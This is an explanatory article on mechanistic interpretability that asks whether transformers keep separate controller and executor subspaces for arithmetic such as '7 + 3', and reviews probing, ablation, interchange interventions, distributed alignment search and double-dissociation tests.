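# Modular computation inside transformers: the evidence for separate controller and executor subspaces

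## What a controller and an executor would be inside a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network used in current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, digits, symbols), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a score for every token that could come next. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that the layers multiply by and add. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover this procedure from the weights and the activations, which are the values inside the network as it processes a particular prompt.

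A transformer that answers 10 to the prompt "7 + 3 =" has done two jobs: identifying the operation as addition and the inputs as 7 and 3, and adding them. These jobs are easy to separate on paper. Changing the plus sign to a minus sign changes the operation but not the inputs, and asking for the answer as a word changes only the form of the output. The hypothesis is that the two jobs are also separate inside the network. A *controller* would be the part of the internal state that determines which operation applies, to which inputs, or in what form the result comes out. An *executor* would be the part of the state and weights that computes the result from the operation and the inputs.

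If the hypothesis held, researchers could switch a model from addition to subtraction by changing only the controller, and they could explain the adder once rather than separately for every kind of question that uses it. But the terms come from systems that engineers designed to have a controller. No study published by October 2026 seems to have demonstrated such a pair, under these names, in an ordinary trained transformer. Describing an experiment on a trained model in terms of a "controller" and an "executor" is therefore an interpretation of the results, and the experimenters usually don't use those words themselves.

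### The residual stream and its subspaces

At each token position, a transformer keeps one vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything earlier layers have added, and it does no processing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

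A subspace is a set of directions in the residual stream, usually far fewer than its full dimension, that one can read or change on its own. Reading it means projecting the vector onto those directions, which keeps the part that lies along them and drops the rest. For example, suppose the state is (5, 10) and the direction of interest is (0.6, 0.8). The amount of the state along that direction is 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11, so the projection is (6.6, 8.8), and the remainder, (−1.6, 1.2), is at right angles to it. Neither coordinate of the state shows the 11 by itself, because it is a sum of both, weighted by the direction.

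The residual stream has no preferred coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the network would behave identically. So a controller, if there is one, need not line up with any single coordinate.

The transformer architecture permits separate controller and executor subspaces but does not guarantee them. Attention heads, the units that move information between positions, each work with a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap. What a head writes stays in its subspace until a later layer removes it. However, a single MLP layer (the other kind of layer, described below) typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues expect demand for those dimensions to be very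 high and expect signals to share them.

### Attention selects and copies, MLP neurons calculate

An attention head computes which positions to read from, then copies information from them. In the first step, it compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each available position and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The matrices that produce the queries and keys form the query-key circuit, which determines where the head reads. The head then uses the weights to average the value vectors from those positions and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. What it copies depends on the output-value circuit, made up of the matrices that produce the values and the output. At the equals sign in "7 + 3 =", a query-key circuit could give most of the weight to the token 3, and an output-value circuit could copy its numerical value.

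So every transformer has one split built into its architecture, between selecting information and transporting it. Elhage and colleagues demonstrate the independence of the two parts by recording the attention weights on one run and holding them fixed on a second. In a model made only of attention layers, the output then becomes a linear function of the input tokens. They also found that the split limits what a single head can do. A head that raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because the part that determines where to read and the part that determines what to copy multiply together, and neither depends on all three words. The architecture therefore has a built-in way to select inputs but not operations, and the selection of operations is the part of the controller hypothesis that needs evidence.

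The MLP layer follows attention and works on each position independently, according to *Assign and Add* (2026), a study of arithmetic in a two-layer transformer. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a non-linear function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

That bend is what lets a stored choice of operation have any useful effect. Let one direction hold *s*, equal to +1 for plus and −1 for minus, and let two others hold the digits *a* and *b*. The correct answer is *a* + *s*·*b*. No linear readout can produce it: flipping *s* would shift a linear readout by the same amount every time, while the correct answer has to shift by 2*b*. Two ReLU neurons are enough, though:

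*s*·*b* = ReLU(*b* − 5(1 − *s*)) − ReLU(*b* − 5(1 + *s*))

When *s* = +1, the first neuron outputs *b* and the second outputs zero; when *s* = −1, their outputs are swapped. Each neuron takes both the operation and a digit as input. Even if a network stores its controller separately from its numbers, it has to combine them somewhere for the operation to affect the result.

### Numbers as points on circles

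The best-understood candidates for an executor use Fourier features. A Fourier feature is a pair of directions that encode a number's remainder modulo some period as a position on a circle. With a period of 10, each step of one is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. Adding 7 and 8 means adding their angles, which gives 540 degrees. This is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5, which is the last digit of 15.

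A network does not store the angle itself. It stores the two coordinates of the point, the cosine and the sine, and combines them with the school identities for the sum of two angles:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 7 and 8, the coordinates are about (−0.31, −0.95) and (0.31, −0.95). The first identity gives −0.10 − 0.90 = −1, and the second gives −0.29 + 0.29 = 0. The result is (−1, 0), the point at 180 degrees.

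Nanda and colleagues found this procedure in a one-layer transformer that they had trained on modular addition; *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises the result and builds on it with addition modulo 113. According to *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), the embedding matrix places each input on circles at a few key frequencies, the attention and MLP layers together compute the cosine and sine of the summed angle, and the output matrices turn those into scores that peak at the correct answer. Several circles work better than one because neighbouring answers on a single circle get nearly the same score. Language models seem to use a related method. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix, which combines circles with a straight direction for size, and add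 by rotation. The models need the straight direction because on a circle of period 10 the answer to "7 + 3" is 0.

A Fourier feature should count as part of an executor only if the remainder can be recovered from it, and a peak in the spectrum doesn't guarantee that. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. To see how a peak can exist without a recoverable remainder, suppose a number *r* + 10*m*, where *r* is its last digit, is represented by the single value *r* + *m*. This code has a component of period 10, but 13 and 22 both become 4, so the last digit is lost. In their experiments, a linear probe (a linear readout trained to predict a quantity from internal activations) scored 85 at reading the last digit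 from a transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For an LSTM, an older recurrent design, trained on the same data, the score was at chance, although the LSTM had the larger peak at period 10.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Earlier analyses of networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime found that the networks used every frequency, and concluded that the algorithm was unlike addition and hard to interpret. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the representation looked complicated because those analyses used the wrong coordinates. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. Their product is the fifth power, 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When each number is labelled by its exponent, multiplication becomes addition on a circle, and the network's representation is sparse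 again.

A network that had to do both operations might contain two executors and select one, or it might contain a single adder and relabel the input numbers before adding them. Either arrangement would include something worth calling a controller. The modular arithmetic networks just described are not evidence for either arrangement, because each was trained on only one operation and had no need to select between two.

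### Three meanings of "separate"

Separation by *component* means that some heads and neurons serve the controller while others serve the executor. Separation by *direction* means that the operation occupies one subspace of the residual stream and the numbers occupy another, regardless of which heads and neurons read them. Separation by *depth* means that earlier layers determine the operation and the inputs, and later layers do the calculation.

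These do not imply one another. The two-neuron switch above keeps *s* and *b* on different directions, but both neurons read both of them, so it separates directions and not components. A network could also separate components and not directions. If one group of heads wrote the operation and another wrote the numbers, but to overlapping directions, projecting out the operation would damage the numbers. Or a network could select addition in layer 5 and, by layer 20, have cleared those directions and put the sum there. Its stages would be separate, but both would use the same subspace. This is plausible because Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons only erase what earlier layers wrote. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether transformers are modular may come from people testing different items on this list.

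*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) describes the closest thing to a controller subspace in large trained models. Ye and colleagues studied six mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The router's scores are a linear function of the residual stream, so they could compute from the router's weights exactly which directions affect the choice. They call the projection onto those directions the control signal and the remainder the content. By construction, changing only the content cannot alter the choice of experts at that layer.

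Any router with fewer outputs than the residual stream has dimensions splits the stream into a control signal and content, even if the router's weights are random. The result is interesting because of where trained models store different kinds of information. Language, token identity and position are mostly in the content. When tokens were clustered by the control signal across several layers, a sample of ten tokens from a cluster contained 4.3 distinct tokens on average, grouped by shared function. For clusters based on the content, the average was 1.1.

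The control signal also changes from layer to layer. At a given layer it predicts that layer's expert about 99% of the time but the next layer's only about 35%, whereas the content predicts the next layer's expert 65 to 75% of the time. Each layer's experts turn content into the control signal for the next layer, which counts against the idea of one fixed controller subspace running through the model. The content also predicts the *current* layer's expert about 67% of the time, although it has no influence on that choice, so a probe can detect information that the model isn't using to make the choice.

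The study provides little direct evidence about "7 + 3" because it contains no arithmetic. Picking an expert also differs from picking an operation, since single experts respond to unrelated concepts, and the chosen expert processes the control signal along with the content. Ye and colleagues consider the two roles entangled in dense models, which have no router, though they suspect that the same pressure to separate the roles exists there.

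Two other papers use language that could be confused with the controller–executor distinction. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extracts compact subspaces that are necessary and sufficient for a task, and finds that separately trained networks arrive at the same ones. The subspace for modular addition can reasonably be called an executor, but it has no accompanying controller. In GPT-2 models, the paper finds a single axis that governs subject–verb agreement. Flipping it inverts grammatical number throughout the generated text, so the axis looks more like a setting than a calculation.

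Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, describes an "execution subspace" and routing in small transformers that sum marked numbers. But those are directions in the space of *weights*, derived from the path the weights took during training, not parts of the state that the network builds on a given prompt. Xu also found the three or four dimensions in models without MLP layers, and adding MLP layers destroyed the pattern.

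### A transformer with a controller built in

A transformer can keep the two jobs apart. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) constructs one that does, with every weight set by hand rather than trained. The network's output is fed back in as its input, and each pass through this loop carries out one instruction. The token positions are divided into a scratchpad for calculation, a memory that holds numbers, and a list of commands. Within each position's vector, every block of coordinates has a fixed use.

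The basic machine has a single instruction, SUBLEQ(*a*, *b*, *c*). It subtracts the number at address *a* from the number at address *b* and stores the result at *b*. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to line *c*, and otherwise it goes on to the next line. Given unlimited memory, this one instruction suffices for any computation. To work out 7 + 3 the machine would need two lines: subtract 3 from a cell that holds 0, which gives −3, then subtract −3 from the cell that holds 7. (The first result is negative, so the programmer sets its jump address to the second line.) One pass goes like this:

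1. An attention head compares the program counter, which is the address of the current line as a string of +1s and −1s, with the address of every position. The match scores highest, and the head copies that line's three pointers into the scratchpad.
2. Two heads use the pointers to *a* and *b* in the same way to fetch the two numbers.
3. ReLU layers do the subtraction in binary: flip the bits of the number at *a*, add one, and add the result to the number at *b*.
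4. An attention layer writes the answer back to address *b*.
5. ReLU layers set a flag to 1 if the answer is zero or less, and update the program counter accordingly.

A further layer corrects the small errors that arise because attention weights never reach exactly zero or one. The whole machine uses nine layers with two heads.

The last step sets the new counter to 2·ReLU(**p**ₙₑₓₜ − flag) + 2·ReLU(**p**_c − (1 − flag)) − 1, where **p**ₙₑₓₜ and **p**_c are the addresses of the next line and of line *c*. The first term is zero when the flag is 1, so the counter becomes **p**_c, and the second is zero when the flag is 0, so it becomes **p**ₙₑₓₜ. This is the same plus-or-minus switch as before, except that an arithmetic result now determines which of two control values is used.

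With 64 positions and 8-bit integers, the construction needs 73 coordinates per position, including six for the program counter, 18 for the pointers of the current line and 16 for the two numbers to subtract. The construction assigns the controller and the executor's data to different directions, and it fetches and subtracts in different layers. Part of the control comes after the arithmetic, because the jump depends on the result. If someone rotated the residual stream of this machine in the way described earlier, each of the 73 coordinates would hold a mixture of all the original ones. The machine would run exactly as before and the subspaces would remain just as separate, but inspecting individual coordinates would not reveal them.

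A second version, FLEQ, deals more directly with choosing an operation. Each instruction carries an extra pointer that acts as an almost pure controller: it selects one function from a fixed list, which can include matrix multiplication and square roots. Each function gets its own region of the scratchpad. Giannou and colleagues, who could set the weights however they liked, say they separated the regions for convenience. They believe one shared region would also work, which would make separate executors optional, but the design would be more complicated.

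Other designs make the controller a separate component. *Modular Neural Computer* (Leon, 2026) also specifies the weights analytically. Its controller network switches on one module per step and supplies memory addresses. All modules receive the same numbers, but the inactive ones output zero. In *Towards Modular Algorithm Induction*, Abolafia, Singh and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a controller to pick from ready-made modules, such as Sum, Max and Increment, and choose where each reads and writes. In *Emergent Discrete Controller Modules for Symbolic Planning in Transformers* (ICLR 2026), Rafiuddin and Khan insert four primitives (assign, add, compare, branch) and a learned selector into transformer blocks. They report gains of 20 to 40 percentage points over strong baselines on the longest inputs of algorithmic benchmarks.

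A built-in controller evidently can help, but that does not make it likely that an ordinary transformer develops one during training. A construction proves that some setting of the weights implements a controller. Training reaches its setting through many small reductions in prediction error, which is the same for a modular arrangement and for a tangled one that gives the same answers. Giannou and colleagues allow that models such as GPT-3 might use similar subroutines, but warn that their own design process has nothing in common with how such models are produced. The experience of Abolafia and colleagues gives further reason for doubt. Their modules were ready-made and only the controller had to learn, yet learning when to stop proved unstable. They therefore supplied an oracle that ended the run once the right answer was in memory, and for multi-digit addition they included only the modules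 the task needs.

The circuits that networks learn vary even for plain addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they share a common algorithm, but the earlier work it reviews found that one-layer MLPs use far more frequencies than one-layer transformers, and that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same task. Fu and colleagues trained models on addition from scratch and found that the result depended on how the tokenizer split the numbers. When an answer spans several tokens, the model has to compute sums modulo 1000, and circular representations appear. When the answer fits in one token, whether they appear depends on the optimizer. Each trained network therefore needs its own test for a controller subspace, for instance copying the activations in the candidate subspace from a run on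 "7 − 3" into a run on "7 + 3" and checking whether the answer becomes 4.

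## How separate control and arithmetic subspaces would be tested

The donor (the prompt that supplies the activations) should differ from the base (the prompt that receives them) in its operands as well as its operation. If activations from "7 − 3" are swapped into "7 + 3", an answer of 4 doesn't show that the candidate subspace carries only the operation. Because the two prompts share their operands, the answer would also be 4 if the subspace contained the operands too, or even if it were the whole residual stream.

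Take "7 + 3" as the base, with the answer 10, and "9 − 2" as the donor, with the answer 7. If the swap moves only the operation, the model should compute 7 − 3 = 4. If it moves only the operands, the model should compute 9 + 2 = 11. If it moves both, the answer should be 7. A swap could also move just one of the two operands, which makes eight possible outcomes:

| | 7 and 3 (both from base) | 9 and 3 | 7 and 2 | 9 and 2 (both from donor) |
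|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus (from base) | 10 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Minus (from donor) | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

All eight numbers differ, so a wrong answer helps show what went wrong. If the researcher swaps the supposed controller and gets 6, the model has subtracted as predicted, but from 9 instead of 7, which means the first operand was transferred along with the operation. A 5 means the second operand was transferred instead. An 8 fits none of the combinations and suggests that the swap disrupted the calculation. The test needs many pairs of prompts because a single pair can mislead. Here, 7 is both the donor's answer and the first number in the base prompt, so a model that merely repeated that number would appear to have received everything from the donor.

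The swap can show that the executor receives its operands separately from the operation. It can't provide evidence about the executor's own neurons, because it changes the residual stream and leaves the weights that do the adding unchanged. That evidence has to come from damaging the neurons or checking whether other tasks use them too.

The four main kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are linear probes, ablation, swaps (technically called interchange interventions), and transfer to tasks not used to find the subspace.

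### Probes and ablation

A researcher could train one linear probe to detect from the state at the equals sign whether the prompt asks for addition or subtraction, and another to recover the first operand. If both work, the state contains that information. Muratore and Mathis (2026) stress in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that whether the network uses it is a separate, causal question. In the mixture-of-experts models, for example, a probe could pick up information that the router did not use. For the same reason, two probes with orthogonal directions do not establish two separate subspaces, because the network may use a different direction to determine the operation.

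Ablation tests whether a model uses an activation. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two versions. Zeroing only that activation tests whether it is necessary, and zeroing everything else tests whether it is sufficient. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on 28 MLP neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing these neurons reduced the model's addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other MLP neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. Most of the model's addition accuracy therefore depends on these neurons, and they can supply most of the layer's MLP contribution to addition on their own, provided that the rest of the network is intact.

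A fall in accuracy does not show what the damaged part did, though. Take the two-neuron switch described earlier, which computes *a* + *s*·*b*, where *s* sets the operation. On "7 + 3", setting *s* to zero makes the two neurons cancel, and the answer is 7. Setting *b* to zero also gives 7, so removing the controller causes the same error as removing an operand. Swapping in values from "9 − 2" would distinguish them, because replacing *s* gives 7 − 3 = 4 and replacing *b* gives 7 + 2 = 9. Also, *s* is never zero in normal operation, so setting it to zero tests the network in a state that it never produces.

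### Swapping part of a state

An interchange intervention inserts a value that the network did produce, on another prompt. To swap a subspace rather than the whole state, Feucht and colleagues use this formula:

**h** = **h**_o + **R**(**R**ᵀ**h**_c − **R**ᵀ**h**_o)

Here **h**_o is the residual stream vector on the base prompt (*o* for original) at one layer and token position, and **h**_c is the corresponding vector on the donor prompt (*c* for counterfactual). The columns of the matrix **R** are *k* mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. **R**ᵀ**h**_c gives the donor state's component along each of these directions, and **R**ᵀ**h**_o gives the base state's. Multiplying the difference between the two by **R** converts it back into a full-length vector. The new state **h** therefore has the donor's values inside the subspace and the base's values everywhere else, and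 the remaining layers then run on **h**.

The result can depend on the choice of directions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that outputs True only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the network outputs True if the sum of the neurons exceeds 1.8. On the base (0, 1), the neurons are at (−0.34, 0.94), so the output is False. On the donor (1, 1), they are at (0.60, 1.28), so the output is True.

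Copying the first input from the donor should turn the base into (1, 1) and the output into True. Copying the first neuron instead gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, and the output stays False. If **R** is instead the single direction (0.94, 0.34), the base's state has a value of 0 along it and the donor's has a value of 1, which are their first inputs. The formula adds 1 × (0.94, 0.34) to the base's state, giving (0.60, 1.28), and the output becomes True. The network does keep its two inputs separate, but a test of individual neurons would have missed this.

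### How DAS finds the subspace

In a large model nobody knows **R** in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it. To look for a controller subspace, a researcher would:

1. Write down a simple causal model of the task, in which an operation and two operands determine the answer.
2. Draw pairs of prompts and use the causal model to work out the answer that each swap should produce, such as 4 for the pair above.
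3. Patch the network's state using the current **R**, run the remaining layers, and compute the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the predicted answer a low probability.
4. Adjust **R** by gradient descent to lower the loss, while keeping all the network's weights frozen.
5. Score the finished **R** on pairs that were not in the training set.

Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs and tested on 512, all drawn from prompts that Llama answers correctly. They searched separately for each task, variable and layer. They tried every value of *k*, the number of dimensions in the subspace, from 1 to 8, and went up to 16 where smaller subspaces did not work well enough. *Boundless* DAS, a variant described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), avoids this manual search by learning how many dimensions a variable needs.

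If a researcher learns a controller subspace and an operand subspace in separate runs, the two may overlap. One solution is to learn both together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general form of DAS, which divides the state into one subspace per variable, all at right angles, plus a remainder that has no effect on the behaviour of interest. Because this method imposes the right angles, only swaps that still work under that constraint count as evidence. The alternative is to learn the subspaces separately and measure their overlap afterwards. To compare subspaces across tasks, Feucht and colleagues averaged the cosines of the angles between them, which gives 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 when one contains the other.

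### What the accuracy score leaves out

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of test pairs on which the patched network gives the answer that the hypothesised algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) says that a perfect score for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. Real scores are usually lower and can vary a lot between variables. Llama does plain addition correctly 97% of the time, but the best subspaces for the two operands scored only 62% and 64% just before the layer-18 MLP. The best subspace for the sum scored 97% just after it.

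One problem with IIA is its baseline. If half of the pairs have the same operation in the base and the donor, swapping the controller should change nothing on those pairs, so a subspace that has no effect would score 50%. The two kinds of pair should therefore have separate scores. Pairs with the same operation are still useful because they show whether a swap has side effects. Muratore and Mathis's rules for an intervention cover both what should change and what should stay the same. For example, swapping the continent the network associates with a place should change its answer to a question about the continent but not its answer to a question about the language.

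IIA also compares only final answers. Muratore and Mathis point out that it does not test the inner workings of the hypothesised algorithm, so two algorithms that predict the same answers get the same score. For example, a controller subspace that seems to represent "subtract" might just hold a copy of the minus sign, and the two would be indistinguishable on prompts written in symbols.

Geiger and colleagues used two checks that help here, the first of which was to test rival algorithms. They trained a small network to take two pairs of objects and output True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The hypothesis that the network first works out whether each pair matches reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. A rival hypothesis, that the network stores the first object and makes all the comparisons in the final step, stayed near the chance level of 50%.

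The second check was to look for smaller parts inside a subspace that had already passed. A language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another had a subspace with an IIA of 100% for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a smaller part of that subspace carried only the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of up to 98%, so the subspace stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them. The same search on the network with four objects stayed at chance, so that network does seem to represent the relation itself.

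The equivalent check for arithmetic would be to learn **R** on symbols and then use a worded donor such as "the difference between 9 and 2". If the answer to "7 + 3" still becomes 4, the subspace represents more than the minus sign.

### Where to make the swap

Replacing the plus sign's vector with the minus sign's before the first layer is the same as retyping the prompt, so the answer becomes 4 whether or not the network has a separate controller. The swap is informative at a position that has already received the operation and both operands, usually the last token, just before the calculation. A researcher who makes the swap too late can tell from the result, because the supposed operand subspace will already contain the finished answer and swapping it will give 7 instead of 11.

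*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math* (2026) uses patching to separate control from arithmetic by depth. It patches between pairs of word problems that differ only in the operation they need or only in their numbers. When the operation differed, patching had its effect mostly in a band of layers ending at layer 36. When the numbers differed, the effect appeared only at layer 40. This is good evidence that the model determines the two at different depths. It can't show that they occupy different directions, because the problems in each pair differ in only one respect, so the patch has no other difference to carry over.

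Prompt pairs that differ in one respect still provide a useful baseline. Copying the whole state from "7 − 3" into "7 + 3" requires no learning and shows how much the operation matters at a given layer and position. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, argue that every learned subspace needs this comparison, since DAS can produce a larger effect than copying the network's whole state does. In their running example, a small model judges a movie review, and one direction learned by DAS moves its answer three times as far as copying the entire final state. They trace most of the excess to DAS's usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a stronger effect.

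They recommend measuring the whole-state effect first, then reporting the learned effect as a multiple of it. If only the learned subspace has an effect at a site, they advise against concluding that the network uses that site. "9 − 2" can't be the donor for this comparison, because copying its whole state should give 7, which is the wrong answer for a controller swap. A careful study would therefore use "7 − 3" to find out how strong the effect should be and "9 − 2" to test whether it is selective.

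### Transfer to tasks not used in the search

DAS optimises **R** to produce the same result that the researcher then reports. Testing on new pairs from the same task helps rule out memorisation, but the subspace could still work through a mechanism specific to that task, or even one that the network does not normally use (the subspace patching illusion). These explanations are much less plausible if the subspace also works on a different task.

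Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain addition prompts to find the Fourier features of the sum. They then used the probes' directions to change the model's answers to questions such as "What is four months after March?". March is month 3, so the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Setting the features to 6 should change the answer to June. They consider the steering's success strong evidence, because probes often find features that have no causal role, and these probes had never been trained on months.

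Success of this kind means that two tasks use the same quantity in the same coordinates, as one would expect if they shared an executor. To test for a controller in a similar way, a researcher could learn the direction that distinguishes addition from subtraction on digits, then use it to turn "two months after July" into "two months before July". Feucht and colleagues left backward questions like this out of their study.

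Failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because the first subspace may still be the executor for the first task while the second task uses a different one.

### Double dissociation when the parts work in series

Neuroscientists' standard test for separate mechanisms is the double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs function A but spares function B, and damage to part B does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) applies this test to subspaces by setting one subspace to zero and measuring performance on two tasks. In recurrent networks, it found double dissociations between subspaces even where single neurons showed none.

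One comparison is between responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. Those tasks share no computation, whereas every arithmetic problem needs both a controller and an executor. Damage to either should therefore lower accuracy on all arithmetic problems, and there may be no task that depends on only one of them.

The psychologist Saul Sternberg considers two parts of a process to be modules if each can change independently of the other, a criterion he calls separate modifiability. Showing this requires one manipulation that affects only the first part and another that affects only the second. Sternberg distinguishes the resulting double dissociation of *subprocesses* from the more familiar one between tasks. For parts in series, "independently" must refer to how well each part works. If the controller switches to subtraction, the executor's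 activations should change because it has a different problem to solve, but it should still solve that problem correctly.

So the thing to measure is the kind of error. A damaged controller should lead to the wrong operation, done correctly. A damaged executor should lead to the right operation, done wrongly. The numbers in this table are invented, and show what a clear result on addition prompts might look like:

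| | Another operation, done correctly | Addition, done wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the controller | 60% of answers | 5% of answers |
| Damage to the executor | 4% of answers | 56% of answers |

The remaining 35% of answers in the first row and 40% in the second are correct. Judged by accuracy alone, the two kinds of damage would seem to do about the same thing. If the rows also had similar error patterns, there would be little reason to think the researcher had found two different parts.

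Errors are easier to classify when the prompts use numbers for which different operations give widely separated answers. For "47 + 38", the correct sum is 85, subtraction gives 9 and multiplication gives 1,786, so an answer of 9 suggests the wrong operation and an answer of 83 suggests faulty addition. For "7 + 3", an answer of 9 could have almost any cause. Setting the controller to zero may leave the network with no operation at all, as in the two-neuron switch, so it is better to damage the controller by replacing its contents with those from a randomly chosen prompt.

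Experiments have already produced errors of the second kind. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even, Llama gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Classifying damage by its symptoms also has a precedent in language models. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) uses a test battery based on human language disorders, and finds that damage to attention layers causes different symptoms from damage to MLP layers. MLP damage tends to make the text vague, formulaic or off-topic.

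Psychologists have long argued about how much a double dissociation proves. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, considers two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely and argues that even such simple cases challenge the inference to separate modules. Addition and subtraction, for example, could use the same adder but have separate small components that prepare the second number for each operation. Damaging each component in turn would then produce a perfect double dissociation, even though the two operations share an executor. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* argues from systematic damage to a simple electrical system that even when a system is modular, double dissociations typically won't reveal what the modules are. The error table is therefore best used alongside swaps, which can test a specific claim about what each part represents.

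### What a full demonstration would need

A convincing case for separate controller and executor subspaces would meet at least five conditions.

1. The swaps are selective in both directions. With "7 + 3" as the base and "9 − 2" as the donor, swapping the controller gives 4 and swapping the operands gives 11. With the prompts reversed, swapping the controller gives 9 + 2 = 11 and swapping the operands gives 7 − 3 = 4.
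2. The subspaces work on operands and operations that were not in the training set. A controller subspace learned from addition and subtraction should also accept multiplication, so a donor of "9 × 2" should turn the answer to "7 + 3" into 21. This is a demanding test. A subspace that fails it might still be a genuine switch between plus and minus, but it would not be a general controller.
3. Several tasks use the same executor. Damaging it should impair all of them, and values swapped in from one task should have the predicted effect in another.
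4. Matched random subspaces do not work. A random 16-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream contains, on average, only 0.4% of a vector's squared length, so it's easy to beat. A fairer comparison would draw random subspaces from the directions in which the activations vary most.
5. The result holds across training seeds, which means repeating both the search for **R** and the training of the network. Geiger and colleagues report the best of three searches on a single trained network, which shows what the search can find but not whether another network would have the same structure. For large models, where retraining costs too much, the nearest substitute is to test several models that different groups trained.

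An untrained network is another useful control. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there was more random structure to search. The comparison with whole-state patching is still needed because, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note, the untrained control calibrates a score for an entire network but does not show whether the trained network uses the particular layer and position where the researcher intervened.

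### What would count against the hypothesis

Two results together would most directly refute a separate controller subspace. First, copying the whole state at the last token from "7 − 3" gives 4, so the operation is available there. Second, when the donor is "9 − 2", every subspace large enough to change the operation also transfers an operand, so the answer is 5, 6 or 7. If this happened at every layer before the calculation, the network would have no separate controller subspace at that position.

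Other results would rule out only part of the hypothesis. If a controller swap worked for the numbers in the training set but not for new ones, the network probably stores particular combinations of operation and operands. If an operand subspace learned on addition failed on subtraction, the network might have a separate executor for each operation. A controller could still select between them, but researchers would have to explain each executor separately. If damage to either subspace caused the same mixture of errors, the claim that the two do different jobs would lose most of its support.

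A single failed search doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, the wrong position or too small a *k*. The network might also encode the operation in a curved way that no linear subspace captures. Non-linear maps could capture such an encoding, but a successful search would then be weaker evidence, which is why Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps. A better safeguard is to run the same search on a network known to have a controller, such as the hand-built machine of Giannou and colleagues with its residual stream randomly rotated. If the search finds the controller there but repeatedly finds none in a trained model, the negative result is meaningful evidence against a separate control subspace in that model.

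## How a subspace test can give a false positive

A test can indicate separate controller and executor subspaces in a network that has neither. Finding that two subspaces are nearly orthogonal doesn't rule this out, because random subspaces nearly always are too.

### Low overlap is what chance produces

Suppose a researcher has learned one matrix, **R**_c, for the controller and another, **R**_e, for the executor's operands, each with *k* columns. A natural measure of how much the two subspaces overlap is

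overlap = ‖**R**_cᵀ**R**_e‖²_F / *k*

The product **R**_cᵀ**R**_e contains the dot product of every controller direction with every executor direction. The squared Frobenius norm, ‖·‖²_F, is the sum of the squares of all *k*² entries. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they are identical.

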